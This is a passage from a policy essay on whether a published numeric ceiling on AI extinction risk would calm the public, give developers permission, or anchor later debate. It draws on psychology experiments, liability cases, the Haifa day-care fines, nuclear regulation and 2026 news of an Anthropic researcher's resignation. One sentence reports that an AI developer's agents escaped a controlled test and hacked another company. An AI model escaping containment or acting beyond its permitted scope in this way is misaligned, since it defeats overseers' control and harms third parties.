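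This helps the objector more than the outrage does. A ceiling uses the vocabulary of aviation and nuclear safety, where people make such choices every working day, so it can make a gamble with everyone's life sound routine. *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a talk on how people frame choices, reports that people who see an issue in terms of sacred values are less willing to compromise, more prone to outrage and more willing to act than people who see it in terms of outcomes. A campaigner who replaces "never gamble with humanity" with "no more than one in a million a year" moves the audience from sacred values to outcomes. If the finding carries over to extinction, she should expect listeners to be more willing to compromise and less willing to act.

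The reaction to the hospital story might not carry over to a ceiling on extinction risk. Robert's refusal would have killed Johnny for certain, whereas a ceiling concerns a very small chance, and people may be less protective of a sacred value when the chance of violating it is tiny. If so, a low ceiling would be less shocking than the story suggests. However, extinction would kill everyone rather than one child, so even a tiny chance of it might still shock people.

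### Jurors and the price of a safer car

Companies have sometimes paid heavily for putting numbers on deaths. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The award, the largest ever in a personal injury case, arose partly because the company had compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design.

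In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether weighing risk against cost itself provokes jurors. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car accident case, varying the company's analysis of risk and cost. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed the two. Viscusi finds this troubling because government agencies make the same comparison when they set safety standards, and because negligence law itself asks whether a precaution was worth its cost. Punishing companies for such analysis also gives them a reason to avoid it.

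In his published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun said the result should surprise nobody. He recalled the 1970s furore over the Ford Pinto, a small car for which Ford had rejected an $11-per-vehicle safety change because of a cost-benefit analysis. The public had known for some twenty years that car makers do such calculations, but the jury in the Malibu case still did not see the practice as ordinary.

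The findings need some discounting because people answering a questionnaire hear no lawyers and don't deliberate with eleven other jurors. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar also argues that a later book of punitive-damages experiments, to which Viscusi contributed, contains errors and overreaches. In a follow-up, *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that mock jurors still punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but that the size of the awards changed with how the analysis was presented at trial.

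The jurors also judged the company after a crash, with an injured person in front of them, and knew that it had decided against the safer design. A regulator publishes an extinction ceiling before any disaster, and the ceiling may force developers to spend more on safety. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a company whose private risk figures come out after a disaster than about a published ceiling. It still counts against the idea that a risk calculation automatically calms the people who learn of it.

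### When the reading falls below the line

The second announcement, that a risk is within the limit, works differently. Beck's complaint about pesticide decrees assumed that people think anything under the limit is harmless, and everyday limits make that an easy mistake.

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency advises householders to fix their homes if a test shows 4 picocuries or more per litre of air. It does not regard lower levels as safe, and it suggests that people consider repairs from 2 picocuries upwards. A family whose test shows 3.9 may still treat the result as a pass and stop worrying, while their neighbours at 4.1 call a contractor, even though the neighbours' risk from radon is only about 5% higher. This can happen because a threshold makes it easy to sort results into safe and unsafe.

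An extinction ceiling could have the same effect even if no official approved of the risk. Suppose a developer reports a yearly risk of 0.9 in a million against a limit of one in a million. Newspapers would probably report that the model had passed. Few readers would keep in mind that a model failing at 1.1 in a million would be nearly as safe, or that the uncertainty in either estimate was much larger than the gap between them.

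The radon case carries over only partly, for two reasons. First, a householder can buy a second test kit, but the public would have to trust an extinction estimate that it can't check, often one from the company that wants to release the model. Second, people may distrust the whole system behind a number. Those who live beside a factory can doubt a reading below the limit because they distrust whoever took it, the limit itself, or the agency's enforcement. Americans already have such doubts about AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Such an audience may not be calmed by hearing that a risk is within the limit.

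Calm can also be appropriate. A family whose house tests at 0.5 picocuries of radon per liter should worry less than one whose house tests at 10, and a limit that helps families see the difference is useful. The objector needs to show that a ceiling would make people calmer than the reduction in risk justifies.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 a very large audience heard a numerical estimate of the probability of extinction, many probably for the first time. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that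 it "could kill us all by the end ...".

Coxon gave no probability. The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's methods for aligning its models with what people intend. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about systems that might arise once AI began to improve itself. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, who was still at the company, wrote that concern at AI developers generally rose with seniority.

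Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow called for people to control the technology. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican House member, wanted a special session of Congress, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency. Employees at several AI companies, including some of Coxon's former colleagues, supported him publicly. Anthropic responded that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

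None of these legislators took the figure as a sign that experts had the risk under control. TechCentral.ie, an Irish trade publication, concluded that if AI did kill everyone, the people developing and promoting it would be to blame.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was angrier still, even though he thinks the number is baseless. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, posted the day after the resignation, he said he did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, so fear of the 10% can't explain his reaction. He was outraged that people who believed the figure went on with the work, like someone who announces that he may be building a weapon of mass destruction and then returns to his desk. A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*,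 he complained that the employees had made their announcement "casually" and called for outside intervention because he no longer expected the companies to behave reasonably.

This is close to what Tetlock found. Readers judged Robert by what he was willing to consider and how he went about it, as well as by what happened to Johnny. In the version with two dying boys, Robert offended readers more when he found the choice easy than when he struggled with it.

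### Whether insiders had already grown used to it

Before any of this happened, Newport said in a 26 June interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that people in Silicon Valley had "completely normalized this idea" that machines might one day replace humanity. He said the rest of the country was only now realizing how strange their beliefs were.

A writer on Talking Points Memo, a political news site, found the numbers themselves strange. He called the habit of assigning probabilities to extinction "extremely Silicon Valley" and compared it to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. He described a community where people identify themselves by their estimates, one as an "under 10% guy" and another at 50 or more, and asked where the figures came from. He took the danger from AI seriously but thought extinction was a poor way to think about it, and preferred to ask what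 would happen if a rogue system seized the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest.

The strongest evidence for the objection is that the people who have traded extinction estimates longest seem to have turned them into small talk. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both carried on building AI even though, as Ghaffary notes, Musk had put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20% and Amodei had given 25% for things going "really, really badly".

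But the estimates may not have caused the familiarity. People who can live with such a gamble are more likely to take the job, and anyone who works on a danger every day may stop feeling it, with or without a percentage. Coxon didn't mention numbers in his explanation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He thought many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes at all.

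Insiders are not calm either. More than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had signed a petition in July asking for a way to slow development. Coxon said that executives who sound measured in the press had expressed fear to him in private. The mathematician and safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that same week, said he did not believe the industry was on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level", but did not specify that level. If these people have normalized anything, it is continuing to work while afraid. An objector concerned with behavior can count that as normalization, but a survey of how worried people feel would not detect it.

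Some observers think the public behaves the same way. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay of 12 October, begins with someone who reads Hubinger's estimate and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. It cites a Yahoo News/YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

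The 53% also makes it harder to explain the reaction to Hubinger by the size of his number. Eleven months earlier, a majority had called the destruction of humanity "likely", a word most people would use for something well above 10%. What was new in September was that someone building the technology warned of it under his own name, in support of a colleague who had just quit. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his shares to vest. Sceptics had often dismissed earlier warnings as marketing, which was harder to do with Coxon because he had given up his shares.

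### The polls before and after

Polls taken after the resignation found a great deal of worry about AI. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In the same survey, 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. Later polls were consistent with this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

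The 63% is ten points higher than the previous autumn's 53%, but some of that difference, perhaps all of it, could come from the wording. The pollsters asked different questions, and "moderate risk" is easier to agree to than "somewhat likely".

Reuters and Ipsos did ask the same question before and after. In August, 36% of respondents said that AI was having a negative impact on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, with 1,277 respondents, 39% said so, the highest share since the series began in March. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points, so the data fit a small rise in hostility or none. The question was also about AI's effect on society in general, and other events could have affected the answers. OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and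 69% of respondents in the September poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Hearing an insider's probability probably didn't make the public noticeably more relaxed, since the negative share in the polls didn't fall.

A few weeks is too short a time to detect normalization, which might set in as people see the same figures repeatedly. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (9 October 2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, recalled an earlier warning, an open letter of March 2023 that cited profound risks to humanity and asked for a moratorium on more powerful systems. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Serazio argues that extinction warnings can be sincere and still advertise the product, since a technology able to end civilization should also be able to handle routine office work. On this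 account, a high number impresses people rather than shocking or calming them, which may still trouble the objector. Congress had done little by the time of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the House was in recess until November.

### What an estimate can show about a ceiling

Hubinger's 10% was a risk estimate that nobody proposed as a limit. It came from an employee of a company that creates the risk, with no promise to stop. A regulator's limit would probably be thousands of times lower and backed by a threat to shut laboratories down, so we can't infer from the September outrage that a limit would cause outrage too.

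The episode does count against a broader claim that objectors sometimes make, that putting any number on extinction makes it sound manageable. Here the number, or at least the man who gave it, made it sound insane. The episode offers no evidence for the narrower claim, that years of hearing "within the limit" would reduce people's concern, because there was no limit in September.

An experiment could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to read about extinction risk from AI with no number, with an expert's estimate, with a regulator's ceiling, or with the ceiling and a company's statement that it had met it. Researchers would ask each group how worried it was and what it wanted the government to do, then send the last group a notice of compliance every month for a year and ask every group again. Tetlock's results suggest that the ceiling alone would anger people. If the objection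 is right, the last group would end the year calmer than the people who saw no number, and would stay calm even if the notices showed the risk rising towards the limit.

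## Whether a published limit gives developers permission

Neighbours who fight a quarry for years may give up once the council sets a limit on blasting. They may dislike the quarry as much as ever, but the council has settled the question and the company can say it is within the limit. According to the licence claim, a ceiling on extinction risk would help developers of advanced AI in the same way, even if the public stayed frightened.

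### Social licence, legal permission and consent

A company has social licence, short for "social licence to operate", when the people its work affects approve of it. Writers usually credit the phrase to Jim Cooney, a Canadian mining executive who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found earlier uses, including a Shell director's speech of June 1996 and an American doctoral thesis about colleges. Each speaker or writer used the phrase as if it were already well known. Vanclay did not find who coined it, but thinks the Royal Society of Arts' 1993 to 1995 inquiry into the future of British companies probably helped to spread the idea.

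Legal permission comes from an office that can attach conditions and revoke the permit, and a court can decide whether a company holds one, but no office issues social licence. CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* reports Cooney's view that companies need both a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies, and that without that support they can end up stuck in legal challenges. When managers at the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition of social licence in the 1990s, they found none and made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

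Consent is a stricter standard than social licence because the community has to agree before work begins. Policy Innovations' *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* reports that many companies resist a duty to obtain consent because they fear losing access to sites and giving a small group a veto. The commentary considers this fear unfounded, citing an estimate that Shell may have saved as much as $72 million in delay costs on a project in the Philippines by working to get consent.

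Vanclay insists that communities grant social licence and companies can't claim it. The absence of protest doesn't prove that a company has it. By this standard, a regulator can't give an AI developer social licence by publishing a number. The claim that a ceiling gives developers licence must therefore mean either that it would lead people to accept the developers' work, or that developers would behave as if people had accepted it. The second could happen without any change in public opinion.

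Community consent is also harder to apply to extinction risk, because the affected community is everyone alive. Villagers can block the road to a mine, but most people have no comparable way to delay an AI project, and nobody could get consent from eight billion people. A published limit might come to be treated as a substitute for consent that nobody sought.

### From whether to build to how much risk to allow

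A published limit could help developers just by changing what people argue about. Once it exists, the obvious questions are whether it is low enough and whether a given model meets it, and anyone who thinks nobody should build the technology has to change the subject to say so.

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), thought the problem starts with the word "risk". In the chapter "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", he advised environmentalists to avoid the risk debate because they would get stuck in it, like the rabbit in the folk tale who punches a figure made of tar.

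He distinguishes a "risk" from a "hazard". A deep pit beside the path children take to school is a hazard, and people want it filled or fenced off without asking for a study. A risk is something an investor or a gambler takes in the hope of gain. Anyone who calls an industrial practice a risk therefore unknowingly concedes that it brings some benefit to weigh against the harm, and that the people in danger share in that benefit.

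Action is then delayed while scientists apply their usual standards of proof to the harm, economists ask what a remedy would cost, and others point out that driving is more dangerous. Winner cites a study of chromosome damage among residents of Love Canal, a chemical waste site in New York. The study's author thought the chemicals might be responsible and that residents faced a higher risk of cancer, but he urged "prudence" in reading the results because he had no control group. Prudence had come to mean waiting for better data, though it might also have meant moving the families.

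People who worry about AI already talk about "extinction risk", so on Winner's account they made the concession long before anyone proposed a ceiling, and avoiding the ceiling would not take it back. But Winner thought "risk" was an entirely suitable word when the uncertainty about a technology is very great, as it was in early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Advanced AI resembles those experiments more than it resembles a polluted river, because people who disagree about whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone can't settle the matter by direct observation.

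The chapter's discussion of genetic engineering is more troubling for supporters of a ceiling. Winner feared a rule that would approve any new genetic configuration for speedy use unless someone could show that it involved "substantial quantifiable 'risk'". Under such a rule a number works as permission, because the rule allows anything whose risk nobody can quantify.

A regulator could instead forbid a model until its developer shows that the probability of extinction is below the ceiling. If nobody can produce a credible estimate for a model, its developer may proceed under the rule that Winner feared but not under this one, even with the same ceiling. Because the probability of extinction is so hard to estimate, the choice between these rules probably matters more than the number set as the ceiling.

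Winner drew his warning from American environmental politics in the 1970s, when oil and chemical companies ran advertisements about the risks of bathtubs and lawn mowers. He doesn't compare campaigners who talked about risk with campaigners who refused to, so it is hard to know how much the first group lost by their choice of words. Campaigners can also ask for a ban and, failing that, a strict limit, but officials may consider only the second request because it is the one they can grant.

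### Handing the choice to people who calculate

A number can also make a political decision look technical. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict rules of calculation when they are politically weak and outsiders suspect them of favouritism, because a calculated answer seems not to depend on the person who gives it. His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which turned cost-benefit analysis into a fixed routine while rivals were attacking its choice of water projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own judgment.

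An objector can infer from this that a regulator would use a ceiling to make a decision about everyone's survival while appearing only to apply a formula. But Porter's history also explains why outsiders might want the formula. The Corps calculated because its opponents were strong enough to demand reasons, and a calculation gave them much more to attack than an official's judgment alone would have.

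The ceiling is easier to attack than the risk estimate a developer compares with it, because anyone can see that one in a million is a choice, and many more value judgments can be hidden in the estimate. Jasanoff (1999), in *The Songlines of Risk*, argues that formal methods such as quantitative risk assessment contain cultural values about what causes harm and how to treat uncertainty.

Suppose the limit on a model's yearly probability of causing extinction is one in a million, and three teams estimate that probability at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 2 million and 1 in 10,000. The model passes on the middle estimate, which is half the limit, but fails on the average, which is about 1 in 30,000, more than thirty times the limit. Whoever chooses between the middle estimate and the average decides whether the public bears the risk, and that choice could easily sit in a technical appendix that no legislator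 reads.

This is a good reason to publish the rule for combining estimates along with the ceiling. Keeping the ceiling secret wouldn't solve the problem, because the same choices would then be made in private with nothing to compare them against.

### Late parents in Haifa

People who defend themselves by pointing to a limit often mean that they owe nothing more. The most natural evidence for objectors to cite is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied parents who collected their children after the 4 p.m. closing time at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The contract specified no consequence for lateness, and in practice a teacher waited with the child.

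For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Then, in six centres chosen at random, they introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres had no fine. After twelve weeks the researchers withdrew the fine without explanation and kept counting for another four weeks.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | While the fine applied | After its removal |
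|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

With about 34 children in each centre and five days in a week, late pickups in the fined centres rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten. The increase built up over three or four weeks, levelled off, and persisted after the fine ended. Lateness then rose slightly further, but that rise was within the range of chance.

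Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data don't show which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, they didn't know what the manager might do if they came late too often, and she might have excluded the child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still knew this after she withdrew it. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the teacher who waited as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, and they went on seeing it that way after the fine ended.

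The result has not held everywhere. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 centres in January 2013. The town had designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and had justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases a child could lose their place. The study compares one year with the next, so something else may have contributed to the drop. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people recruited online and asked what they would do. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves, and moral attitudes to lateness didn't shift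 in the way the Haifa explanation suggests. People may be less punctual in practice than they say they would be in a questionnaire.

Together, the three studies show that a mild penalty can weaken a rule that people had been following out of decency, but does not always do so.

### How far a fine resembles a ceiling

A ceiling forbids risk above a certain level and charges nothing for risk below it, so a developer doesn't buy anything by complying. The explanation that a fine lets people buy the right to break a rule therefore applies poorly to a ceiling, unless the penalty for exceeding it is a modest fine. A rich company could then treat the fine as a price, as the Haifa parents did.

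The announcement in Haifa did contain something closer to a ceiling. The centre still closed at four, but parents paid nothing if they arrived before ten past. If parents had started to aim for 4:09, they would have done what the licence claim predicts of AI developers. Gneezy and Rustichini report how many parents were late but not how late they were, so their results can't show whether this happened.

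The explanation about information applies much better to developers. A developer today doesn't know how a government would respond if it believed the developer was running a serious risk of killing everyone. The government might do nothing, or it might seize the company's computers. That uncertainty could restrain a cautious board, and a published ceiling with a stated penalty would remove some of it.

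Gneezy and Rustichini model this with two kinds of manager. A severe manager can expel a child, and a mild one can only impose a fine. Parents can't tell which kind they face, so they limit their lateness. As soon as a manager imposes a fine, they conclude that she is mild and come as late as they like. The fine gives permission in this model because it reveals that the manager can't do anything worse. A regulator that announced a ceiling together with the power to shut a laboratory down, and had the staff to do it, would show that it was severe.

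The model also applies only if there is some restraint to lose. Most Haifa parents had been arriving on time out of consideration or mild fear. It is much less clear that AI developers are holding back for similar reasons. By Jacob Coxon's account, his former colleagues at Anthropic kept building because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. People who reason this way already feel justified in continuing, so a published limit could give them little further permission.

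Developers may still use compliance as a defence once something goes wrong. The UK government's *Nuclear regulatory review 2025* says that people in the nuclear sector use complex procedures to protect themselves, and that the system excuses poor outcomes when somebody followed the process well. This criticism is more about procedures than numbers, but a numeric limit could be used in the same way. A company whose model nearly escaped control could say that its estimate had been 0.6 in a million, and a regulator that had approved the estimate would have a reason to agree.

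Staying under a published limit is a weaker defence where operators also have a duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk, as at British nuclear sites, because it doesn't show that they met that duty.

### An objection to the people who choose the number

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a charge similar to the claim that a published limit gives developers permission. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over the setting of risk tolerances. They say these groups appeal to an arms race with China and to "speculative" existential risks to speed AI into military use at lower safety standards. The comparison is with the standards for power plants and defence systems, since governments had never agreed on a limit for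 AI.

Much of the paper concerns terms borrowed from engineering, such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers start with a limit and then gather evidence that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that in Google DeepMind's framework the safety case produces the target, which should have been set independently beforehand. They also criticize promises such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe" for defining neither the catastrophe nor a quantitative threshold. As an example of proper practice, they reproduce an industrial scale whose strictest level allows a safety function to fail between 1 and 10 times in 100,000 demands.

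These critics want more numbers, and they want elected representatives, regulators and the public to deliberate over them. They cite Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk. Starr held that in a democratic society a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when experts also decide how much risk to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West object mainly to who sets the limit. They object if a company publishes a ceiling of one in a million, but most of their objection disappears if a legislature adopts the same figure after a proper debate. Their objection gets stronger if the company withdraws its figure and carries on, because they blame the absence of agreed limits for the present "implicit acceptance of arbitrary risk tolerances". The AI Now Institute, summarizing their paper, says that society, not just technologists,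 must answer the question "How safe is safe enough?"

The history of these limits is open to dispute. Starr also appears in Winner's chapter, as an advocate of nuclear power who was "well advised" to make risk his theme because that framing favoured him. Both portraits may be accurate, since Starr could have believed in democratic limits and also expected them to help his industry. A limit with a respectable democratic origin is therefore not necessarily strict.

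A democratically set limit would also give developers stronger permission than a limit they set themselves. A developer that met a limit adopted by parliament could fairly claim that the public had a say. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably not object, since the public is entitled to accept a risk to itself. An objector who thinks nobody may accept a chance of extinction on behalf of others will find the parliamentary limit worse than the company's. Both can oppose a company's limit but disagree about what should replace it.

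### The request from the Sizewell B inquiry

Britain had a version of this argument in the 1980s, when the state electricity company wanted to build a nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield led a long public inquiry into the plan, and in his 1986 report he recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power stations.

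HSE (1988) gives Layfield's reasons for requesting figures at the start of its document on tolerability. "The opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk," he had written. He thought the public had too little information to understand the basis on which officials regulated nuclear safety. As a first step, he wanted a document published so that the public, experts and Parliament could express an opinion on it.

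Sizewell B is evidence against the claim that developers need a published limit to get permission. The government approved the reactor in March 1987, before the public had seen HSE's figures on tolerable risk. That December, a minister told Parliament that HSE planned to publish a discussion document on the subject in the new year (Hansard, 1987).

The episode is weaker as evidence that publication gives the public real influence. Layfield's recommendation shows what he hoped the document would do, but public comments on a document may not affect the decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, still applies the framework.

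### The missing refusal

The best evidence that a published numeric limit restrains developers would be a project that a regulator refused or closed because its estimated risk exceeded the limit. Clear examples are hard to find, and there are none in AI because no government has set a limit on extinction risk from AI models.

The nearest AI examples involve capability thresholds. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that thresholds are among the few mechanisms that might make a company withhold a model, provided that people outside the company help to set them. In their own examples, however, the companies added safeguards and released the models. In March 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and it sped up its protective measures. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with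 stronger security after finding that the model could give more help with parts of the process of acquiring biological weapons.

Even if regulators rarely refuse applications, limits may still restrain developers. An engineer who finds that a design breaks the limit will usually change it before showing it to the regulator, and a company that can't meet the limit may never apply. A perfectly effective limit and one so loose that everything passed would both produce no refusals. Telling them apart would require knowing what companies would have built without a limit.

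There is indirect evidence from the British nuclear industry, where developers haven't had an easy time under published limits. The government's 2025 review, which also criticizes process, is mainly concerned with high cost and delay, and it partly blames these on the system's aversion to risk. The difficulty could come from the duty to go below the limit, or from other rules.

### Developers above and below the line

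A published limit is most likely to act as permission for developers already below it and as a restraint on those above it. Suppose five companies are building advanced AI. Four each create a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 in a million, and the fifth creates a risk of 100 in a million. Together they expose the public to a risk of about 100.4 in a million a year.

A regulator now publishes a ceiling of one in a million for each company. Suppose the objector is right that the four careful companies will relax, and each rises to 0.9 in a million. If the regulator can force the fifth company down to the ceiling, the total risk falls to 4.6 in a million. The public is more than twenty times safer, even though four companies took the ceiling as permission to become nine times more dangerous.

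If the regulator has no power over the fifth company, the total rises to 103.6 in a million. If all five companies were careful to begin with, it rises from 0.5 to 4.5 in a million. In both cases the ceiling only does harm, and the objector would have been right to oppose publishing it.

Whether a published limit raises or lowers risk depends on whether any developer exceeds it and whether the regulator can make them comply. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, the industry is so far above a one-in-a-million limit that the limit gives it very little room to take more risk. If the sceptics are right and the true risk is far below one in a million, a limit could only encourage developers to take more risk, though the added danger would be tiny.

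A ceiling works badly when the true risk is high and the official estimate is low. If a company runs a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction, but a regulator has signed off on an estimate of 0.8 in a million, the company has the permission that the objector fears. A stricter ceiling would help little, because whoever got the estimate down to 0.8 could probably get it down to 0.08. The regulator would need the power to reject the estimate and keep the model off until the company produced a better estimate.

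## Whether the first number fixes the range of debate

The anchoring claim is that a published ceiling pulls later proposals towards itself, so it could matter even if no government adopts it. A committee that starts by asking whether someone's published figure is slightly too high or too low has already let that person settle most of the question. Psychologists have studied anchoring since the 1970s.

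### Measuring the pull of a number

People who consider a number just before estimating something tend to give an estimate closer to it. *What have I just done?*, a paper on how anchors affect memory, gives the example that people who first say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles guess a greater length than people who first compare it with 70 miles.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure anchoring. One group estimated a set of quantities with no anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of their guesses became the low and high anchors. Other participants first said whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors, then gave their own estimate. The anchoring index is the difference between the two anchored groups' median estimates, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0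 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors. Some popular accounts, such as Shortform's *The Anchoring Effect*, define the index with averages, which a few extreme guesses can distort.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes an experiment in which visitors to a San Francisco museum estimated the height of the tallest redwood after comparing it with either 1,200 feet or 180 feet. Their average estimates were 844 and 282 feet. The estimates differed by 562 feet and the anchors by 1,020 feet, so the anchoring index, which is the ratio of the two differences, was 0.55.

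Very small probabilities need a logarithmic scale, which counts each tenfold change as one step. Suppose one group sees a ceiling of 1 in 100 and proposes 1 in 1,000, while another sees 1 in a million and proposes 1 in 100,000. The anchors are four steps apart and the answers are two steps apart, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Ordinary subtraction would give about 0.1, because the low figures are negligible next to the high ones. At an index of 0.5, an anchor ten times stricter makes the answers about three times stricter.

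The index can't show whether an anchor raised or lowered people's answers, because that requires a comparison with the group that saw no anchor. If people who had seen no number would have proposed 1 in 10,000, then in this example the ceiling of 1 in 100 made those who saw it laxer, and the ceiling of 1 in a million made those who saw it stricter. The objection requires the published ceiling to be laxer than what people would have proposed without it.

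It is also unclear whether an anchor changes people's beliefs or only the numbers they give. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon asked people for the weight of a giraffe, and those who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower answers in pounds. Yet they did not think the giraffe was any shorter, and they gave the same answer as other people when asked how many grand pianos would balance it. Frederick and Mochon conclude that an anchor distorts how people turn an impression into a number, not the impression itself. A committee could therefore fear extinction as much as before but still set a looser limit, and developers would be bound only by the limit.

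Units can have a similar effect. When 131 judges at an American conference sentenced the same fictional killer, those who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average and those who answered in months gave the equivalent of 5.5 years. "One in a million a year" and "1 in 10,000 a century" describe the same extinction risk, but a committee that starts from one may not end up as strict as a committee that starts from the other.

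### How well the effect replicates

Anchoring in its basic form is among the most reliable findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four showed the effect, and it was larger than in the original study.

The evidence for anchoring is weaker when people only notice a number in passing than when they compare other numbers with it. An early experiment suggested that diners would pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no such effect when they tested incidental numbers like these. The stronger evidence would apply to a ceiling on extinction risk, because anyone proposing a limit would compare it with limits already published.

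Expertise gives partial protection against anchoring. An article in *Law and Human Behavior*, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, finds that salient numbers sway legal decisions about damages and prison terms, though several factors can weaken the effect. People who know a redwood's height ignore the anchor when asked to estimate it. There is no comparable fact about how much extinction risk to allow, so a committee has less to check the first number against than someone estimating the height of a tree.

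### Caps on damages

The closest evidence on published ceilings comes from American courts, where many states cap jury awards. A cap resembles a numeric tolerance because a legislature publishes a maximum and other people then choose numbers below it.

Sharkey (2005), in a law review article on caps in medical malpractice cases, describes an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues in which mock jurors decided awards for pain and suffering. Some of them learned that the law capped such awards at $250,000. For a broken wrist, jurors who knew of the cap awarded $15,718 on average, about four times the $3,895 the others awarded, even though the cap was far above both averages. For a badly broken arm, the averages were similar, at $183,502 with the cap and $175,517 without. For a broken back that left the victim paralysed, the cap lowered awards.

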